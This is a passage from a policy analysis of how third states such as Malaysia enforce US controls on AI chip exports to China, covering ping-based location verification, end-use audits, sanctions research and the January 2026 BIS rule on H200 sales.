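The Proliferation Security Initiative covers only goods connected with weapons of mass destruction. Both Malaysia's directive and the American rules of 2022 connect AI chips with such weapons, so a government could probably use the Initiative to stop chips going to a known nuclear weapons laboratory. But most smuggled chips presumably go to companies that train or run AI models. Stretching it to cover those companies would give China a stronger argument that the Initiative is a tool of American policy, and might upset members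 that joined to stop nuclear weapons.

A separate scheme would first have to define which chips it covers. Total processing performance (TPP) is an obvious measure, but the United States has often changed which chips it restricts. Each member would also need a law that lets officers hold chips in transit, as Malaysia's does. The Security Council could hardly extend Resolution 1540 to require such laws for AI chips, because China has a veto.

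Officers would also need to find out quickly whether a shipment was legal. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell certain older AI chips to China case by case, so a shipment addressed to China may have a licence. A four-hour deadline for answers, like the one in the Marshall Islands boarding agreement, would suit airports, where a shipment may fly out the same day.

The most useful information would probably come from Nvidia and the companies that build its servers, since they have serial numbers and delivery addresses. Sales figures alone can mislead about where chips are. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister in Singapore, told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia billed companies there for far more, but those goods never entered the country.

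Governments would also have to agree on who pays when they delay a legal shipment by mistake, since an operator that waits a month for its servers could lose a lot of money.

The old criticism that the Initiative's members choose their own targets would be harder to answer for chips. Nearly every government agreed that Libya should not have nuclear weapons, but governments do not agree that Chinese companies should be denied AI chips, and Malaysia and Singapore do a great deal of business with China. A small group of customs services that share tips about false declarations would therefore be more realistic than a pledge by 100 states. Malaysia could justify taking part by saying it was enforcing its own law.

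Better tips would help even without a new scheme. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports to BIS (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Singapore's investigation began with a single informant. Rewards might also attract unfounded accusations against competitors, which BIS would need staff to check.

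### Visits, audits and records

BIS can visit a buyer abroad to check that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. These end-use checks sometimes expose a problem. Morrison Foerster describes the case of ALX Solutions, a California company whose owners allegedly sent chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX failed an end-use check in Singapore. The company had been set up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips, which a careful supplier might have noticed without a site visit.

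Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year and set aside several million dollars for enforcing semiconductor controls. The money should pay for more checks, but the work is growing quickly. A team visiting one site every working day would need more than five months to visit all 117 of Malaysia's approved data centre projects. The visits also need local cooperation.

An inspector can compare the servers' serial numbers with the supplier's records, but this only shows which servers are there that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes a bill that would accept "periodic" inspections, because an operator who knows the date could prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

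Suppliers can check too. Morrison Foerster advises them to include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with official checks in their contracts. It also suggests confirming that a customer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders. This is a good way to spot a front company, since a rented office cannot run a thousand AI chips. But suppliers want to keep selling, so they have less reason than BIS to look hard at a big customer.

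Regular reporting by data centres, which Malaysia does not require, would give inspectors a current list to check. Most of the burden would fall on honest operators, and inspectors would still need to verify the records, because a smuggler could file a false report as easily as a false customs declaration.

### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help to prove where it is. In the method that Congress has discussed most, called ping-based location verification, a trusted computer sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer for it. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the time sets a limit on the distance:

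maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted computer is in Kuala Lumpur. If a chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip has not gone to China, provided nobody has stolen its key. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, broken or in storage.

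The Chip Security Act would require a check of this general kind. Members of the House introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

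The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips when companies export, re-export or transfer them abroad. The department could choose location pings, but it could also accept inspections or statements from companies, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. As worded, the requirement would not cover chips already installed abroad unless someone moved them to a new owner or country.

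The Senate's version is stricter. It would require built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would then study further measures, including ways to prevent tampering and verify what work a chip is doing, and could later make them compulsory.

Senators planned to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks. The House had already passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is not yet clear which deadline and which kinds of check the final text will keep.

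### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Both statements could be honest, since a company may know how to build a feature without knowing how well it will work on millions of chips in other people's buildings.

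Security is a more serious concern. Software that answers outside messages gives hackers something new to attack, and a fault in it could affect every data centre that uses the chip. Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting the feature to reporting. A feature that could also switch the chip off would be much riskier, and foreign customers would have good reason to fear that Washington might shut off their chips during a dispute.

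The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is largely convincing for chips in commercial data centres, because the operator usually advertises the building's location and the timing of a reply reveals nothing about customers or their data. The argument would be weaker if the government later demanded proof of what the chips were computing.

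Buyers might still distrust a chip that American law requires to report its position. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues against putting chip rules in the defence bill because he thinks they would harm the American industry. The Action Fund expects the opposite, because it thinks BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push countries towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit. It argues that BIS could approve more sales if it could check where chips are.

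The Action Fund's argument depends on what buyers get in return for accepting location checks. A Malaysian company might gladly accept them if they cut the wait for a licence from six months to two weeks. It would have less reason to do so if it still had to wait as long, especially if a Chinese supplier offered a weaker chip with no conditions.

### What location does not show

These checks would not detect a customer in Beijing remotely using a server in Kuala Lumpur, because customs officers would see a lawful import, inspectors would find every serial number in place, and the chips would respond to pings on time. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* allegation that Li Ming helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. If that is right, some of the chips may never have needed to reach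 China.

The operator has contracts and payment records, and Morrison Foerster recommends that it also log who connects, when and from where. But the account may belong to a reseller in Singapore, and the login may come from an office there, even if the work is for a company in China. Investigators would then have to find out who owns the reseller and who its customers are.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let BIS control access to chips over a network. This would give BIS a firmer legal basis than it has under the November rule, which must rely on existing law. Operators would still have to identify the real customer behind each account.

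Checking what customers are computing might help with this. If a check could distinguish a large training run from video ranking, the exemption for recommender systems would be easier to apply, and operators would know which accounts to question. But customers would have to reveal something about their work, and even a reliable check wouldn't show whom they were doing it for.

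## Why some third states complied and others did not

Norway opened a police inquiry into Kongsberg about a month after it heard the American allegation. Malaysia took six years to pass the export control law that the Security Council had required. In 1982, four European governments told their companies to go ahead despite an American ban. A simple comparison of what each government stood to gain and lose by complying explains much of the difference. It also suggests that countries with AI data centres will be harder to persuade than Japan was, partly because the United States has itself been licensing AI chip sales to China.

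### A simple model

A government that enforces a control gives up whatever its country earned from diversion, and it has to pay for inspectors, licensing staff and delays at the port. A government that does nothing keeps the income but risks a penalty. It is better off enforcing when:

benefit offered + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) > income from tolerating diversion + cost of enforcement

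Suppose a port earns $50 million a year from traders who divert goods, and proper inspections would cost $20 million. The United States offers training and easier licences worth $10 million, and threatens restrictions that would cost the port $300 million. The port gains by enforcing if it thinks the chance of restrictions is above 20 per cent. If the training and licences were worth $40 million, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

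Compliance can also improve a government's own security. Norway had Soviet submarines off its coast, so it had a reason to act whatever Washington offered. Good evidence makes enforcement easier because the police know whom to search. It also makes a penalty for inaction more likely, because the government can no longer plausibly deny the problem. Enforcement is easier to defend at home when the government has already accepted a legal duty to act.

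Governments are often divided internally. In Japan, the ministry that policed exports also promoted them, while other ministries had to deal with the Americans. Enforcing the controls would have hurt different people than a penalty for not enforcing them.

### Toshiba Machine's gamble

The same reasoning works for a company. Toshiba Machine's contract for the four largest milling machines was worth $17.4 million, and King's College London put the cost of its one-year export ban at over $100 million. If the whole contract had been profit, the sale would have stopped being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passed about 17 per cent:

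$17.4 million ÷ $100 million = 17.4 per cent

The company's profit was smaller than the contract price. If it was a tenth of the price, the break-even chance falls below 2 per cent. But the $100 million was lost sales, and only part of that would have been profit. If the company made the same margin on both, the break-even chance is again about 17 per cent.

Japan's 1987 reform allowed bans of up to three years. If each year of a ban cost the same, the maximum ban would have cut the break-even chance of punishment to about 6 per cent. The sanctions the US Senate wanted could have cost the parent company $4 billion in sales in a single year, so the contract would not have been worth the risk even if the chance of punishment was slightly less than half a per cent.

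Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed to sell after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China. France justified its sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine could reasonably conclude that it was unlikely to be punished, and that if it refused, a French competitor might get the order.

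### Why allies give in and also cheat

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) starts with a puzzle from the early 1990s. Iraq would not leave Kuwait, even though UN sanctions cost it roughly half of its prewar national product. The United States only withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and the Israeli government elected afterward agreed to stop building new settlements.

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that a government resists pressure when it expects many more disputes with the country applying it, because giving in now would make it look weak later. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it can mostly weigh its immediate losses, and it concedes more. But a state is also reluctant to threaten an ally, and does so only when the ally would lose much more than it would itself. Drezner reports that statistical tests strongly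 supported this argument.

Japan fits Drezner's argument well, because it traded about 29 times as much with the United States as with the Soviet Union. The pipeline dispute fits less well, because American companies were also losing business, and the argument therefore implies that Reagan should not have tried to coerce the Europeans at all.

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Early's *Busted Sanctions* examined 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 and found that American allies were far more likely than other countries to trade heavily with the target. They traded for profit, and the alliance gave them political cover. Early's main example is the United Arab Emirates, whose trade with Iran grew faster after it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Dubai eventually had more than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses, and over 200 ships left for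 Iran every day.

*Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early 2012), which uses the same 96 cases, found that allies cooperate when they would lose little by it and trade with the target when the profits are large. The United States therefore has more trouble getting help from the allies whose help matters more.

These findings are compatible. Drezner studies what an ally does after a serious threat, while Early studies how allies behave in general, usually without being threatened. An ally may leave its traders alone because it expects no penalty, then comply when a penalty starts to look likely. The Emirates had tolerated diversion for years, but two weeks after the United States proposed its list of lax countries in February 2007, the economy minister was promising a law.

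The type of alliance may matter too. *With Friends Like These*, a study its authors summarize in *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, found that large, long-term deployments of American troops reduced sanctions-busting trade only in countries with a formal defence pact.

A controlling state's threats and offers also have to be credible. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, analysed 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly sanctions went together with more cooperation. Other countries usually prefer to let the leading state bear the costs, so it has to threaten them or offer them something. They take it more seriously if it has accepted visible costs itself or made commitments through an international institution, because backing down would then be embarrassing.

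The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union in 1982, which helps to explain why its sanctions failed that year. According to Martin, American companies also lobbied to weaken the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. European governments could see that Reagan would struggle to escalate the dispute.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that coalitions tend to fall apart because governments agree to sanctions and later backslide. International organisations help by reassuring each member that the others are keeping their promises. Drezner found that coalitions without that support did worse than a country acting alone.

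CoCom gave its members some of this reassurance. Today the United States negotiates chip controls with one government at a time, and Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies stocked up on foreign machines and chips between the American announcement and the allied ones. Most sanctions researchers study whether the target changed its policy. An export control can succeed by slowing the target down even if the target concedes nothing, so their research is a better guide to how third states behave than to whether controls work.

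### Comparing the cases

The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Case | Shared view of the threat | Evidence | Leverage | Reward | Legal basis | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1986–88 | Yes | Weak at first, then confessions | US market | Milder sanctions | CoCom rules | Few licensing staff | Denials for most of a year, then reform |
| Norway, 1987 | Yes | Company files | US market and components | Milder sanctions | CoCom rules | Good police, weak customs checks | Quick inquiry, then reform |
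| Pipeline states, 1982 | Mostly no | Not in dispute | Penalties on companies | None | Disputed US claim | High | Refusal |
| Neutral countries, 1985–90 | Varied | General signs of diversion | US components | Easier licences | Negotiated arrangements | Varied | Partial cooperation |
| Emirates, 2003–10 | Partly | Seized centrifuge parts | Threatened export restrictions | Nuclear and arms deals | Resolution 1540 | Low | Law in 2007, some seizures, no regulations by mid-2010 |
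| Malaysia, 2003–10 | Little sign of it | Seized centrifuge parts | Weak | Better relations, trade | Resolution 1540 | Low, then good | Law in 2010, then working licence system |
| Netherlands, 2019–26 | Partly | Not in dispute | Foreign direct product rule | Control over its own exports | Dutch law, no treaty | High | Many controls, resistance to more |
| Malaysia, 2025–26 | Little sign of it | Limited | Chip supply, US market | None announced | Its own 2010 law | Export permits, no import records | Permits and seizures, Chinese customers still welcome |

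Leverage alone was clearly not enough, since European governments defied severe American penalties in 1982. Those governments had never agreed to the ban. Japan and Norway had accepted CoCom's rules, so they could hardly defend the sale, though they could dispute the evidence.

Shared rules were not enough either. Britain, France and Italy had also accepted them, but they faced much less American pressure and ignored the Norwegian police's requests for help.

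Administrative capacity mattered most after a government had decided to act. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?*, a doctoral dissertation, describes two theories of why states comply, one based on clear rules, capacity and time, and the other on costs, benefits and outside pressure. Malaysia needed both capacity and pressure, first years of training and drafting and then the deadline of a summit.

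Weak enforcement also affects what companies do when they are unsure whether a product is controlled. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, American companies in this position during the CoCom years tended to refuse the order or ask for permission. Foreign companies were more likely to ship the product, especially where governments spent little on enforcement.

### Limits of the comparison

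The table has eight cases and six possible causes, so it cannot show which cause mattered most. Several of the causes also tend to occur together. CoCom members, for example, had a shared enemy, a common set of rules and a lot of trade with the United States.

The cases are also unusual in that someone discovered them. If a customs service quietly turned smugglers away, or a smuggler was never caught, there is no case to study. Drezner complains that research on sanctions concentrates on famous disputes between adversaries and misses quieter successes between allies. Martin notes that a dataset of sanctions also leaves out situations in which every country waited for another to act first and nobody did.

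Nobody can know what these governments would have done without American pressure. Malaysia might have passed its law in 2011 without the summit, and Norway might have reformed its law out of embarrassment alone. The model can also explain too much, because whenever a government complies, an analyst can find some benefit big enough to have persuaded it. The model is more useful for predicting which requests a government will find burdensome.

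### What is different about AI chips

A government that stopped shipments of centrifuge parts could say the Security Council required it to. No treaty or resolution requires governments to keep AI chips from Chinese companies, so Malaysia would have to justify doing so to its public as a favour to Washington or a matter of self-interest.

Third states are also less likely to see China as a threat than CoCom members were to see the Soviet Union as one. Lind and Mastanduno think Japan comes closest to the American view, because it has a territorial dispute with China. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China, and the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it.

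China can also punish a country for cooperating, so the right-hand side of the inequality needs another term, the chance of retaliation multiplied by its cost. Retaliation was a smaller concern in the Cold War, when the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom countries' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2025 it threatened to stop supplying rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, to South Korean companies if they sold equipment containing them to American military contractors.

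Host states also risk losing a lot of legal income. A government that stopped diversion through Dubai in 2003 would have lost some trade, much of it illegal. Malaysia's data centres, by contrast, legally rented about half their capacity to the Chinese market. The data centre investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026 was worth about two-fifths as much as the semiconductor trade with the United States that Washington could threaten. Neither figure measures income, so they cannot be used directly in the model, but the gap between them is far smaller than the gap between Japan's American and Soviet trade.

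The model therefore predicts that Malaysia will act against smuggling, which earns it little, more readily than it will turn away Chinese tenants. This matches what happened in late 2026, when customs officers seized servers at the airport but the prime minister refused any condition that would keep Chinese investors out.

Rewards could make third states more willing to comply. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, found that Asia-Pacific governments increasingly saw export controls as a way to win acceptance as trading partners and attract high-tech manufacturing. Malaysia largely acted on this view, but the United States still put it on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The United States had reasons for the listing, but other governments may conclude that good export controls bring them very little benefit.

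Chinese chips could gradually weaken American leverage. If Malaysian data centres can buy adequate chips from Huawei, a threat to withhold Nvidia's will matter less to them. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where foreign manufacturers redesigned their products without American parts to escape US controls. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. The threat still works for now, as the Gulf states showed by accepting strict conditions to get Nvidia's chips.

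A government may also doubt that its sacrifice will achieve anything. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western technology but used it badly. Managers at one chemical plant asked British suppliers to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Chinese companies are much better at learning from what they buy, and Lind and Mastanduno suggest that controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the controls make Chinese AI more expensive but do not stop it. That effect may matter a lot to Washington, but it is less likely to persuade a country that would lose half its data centre customers.

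### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more advanced version of the H100 with faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it would now decide case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth (the rate at which they exchange data with memory) under 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer B200.

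To qualify, an exporter has to show or certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale
- the total computing power of that model sold to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received
- the chips are not for military or weapons use
- the buyer screens its own customers and will keep barred users from connecting remotely
- BIS has a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
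- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from every shipment in the United States

Testing brings the chips into the United States, where they can be taxed as imports. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of these chips, except those for certain American uses. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) that this essentially carried out his promise that the United States would receive a quarter of the sales revenue.

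Under the rule, BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to re-export these chips to China from another country, or to sell them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. ByteDance could therefore get a licence for H200s in Beijing more easily than its subsidiary could in Singapore. The difference is partly justified, because BIS can set conditions on a direct sale and test the chips first. But a Singaporean official could fairly ask why the US treats the same chip as more dangerous in Singapore than in China.

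Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Many in Congress disagreed. At a hearing on 14 January, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy.

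BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The entries were marked "Approved, not shipped". ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the figure at 272,000 as of May, so the two may be counting different things. It also reports that the approved customers included companies that the Pentagon lists as helping the Chinese military. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

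China was slower to accept the chips. In January its customs service reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The following month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. If so, Beijing's restrictions were increasing demand for data centres in the same third states that Washington wanted to police.

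Sales then rose sharply. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

These sales make it harder for the United States to ask other countries for help. In the same quarter, Malaysian customs officers seized $12.2 million worth of servers, about 0.5% of the value of Nvidia's legal sales to China. The servers may have held newer chips that BIS would not have licensed, but the comparison is still awkward for Washington. Martin's research suggests that other countries cooperate more when the leading state visibly bears costs, but the United States was collecting a share of the revenue from these sales. CoCom had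 a similar problem in the 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno write that as Washington asked for more exceptions for its own companies, other members did the same.

The United States had also made its controls look negotiable. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. A government that expects Washington to trade a control away has little reason to lose Chinese customers by enforcing it.

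The January rule arguably helps. It narrows what the United States asks of third states, which no longer have to treat every advanced chip as too dangerous for any Chinese company. BIS also requires Chinese buyers to screen customers and disclose remote users, much as it wants data centres in Malaysia to do. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, smugglers should earn less from selling them.

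The last of these benefits was probably small for most of 2026, because few licensed chips were reaching China. The policy damaged American credibility anyway, since other governments could see it as soon as Trump announced it. If Nvidia's halt continues, smugglers will face even less legal competition, while Malaysia and Singapore can still cite the licences.
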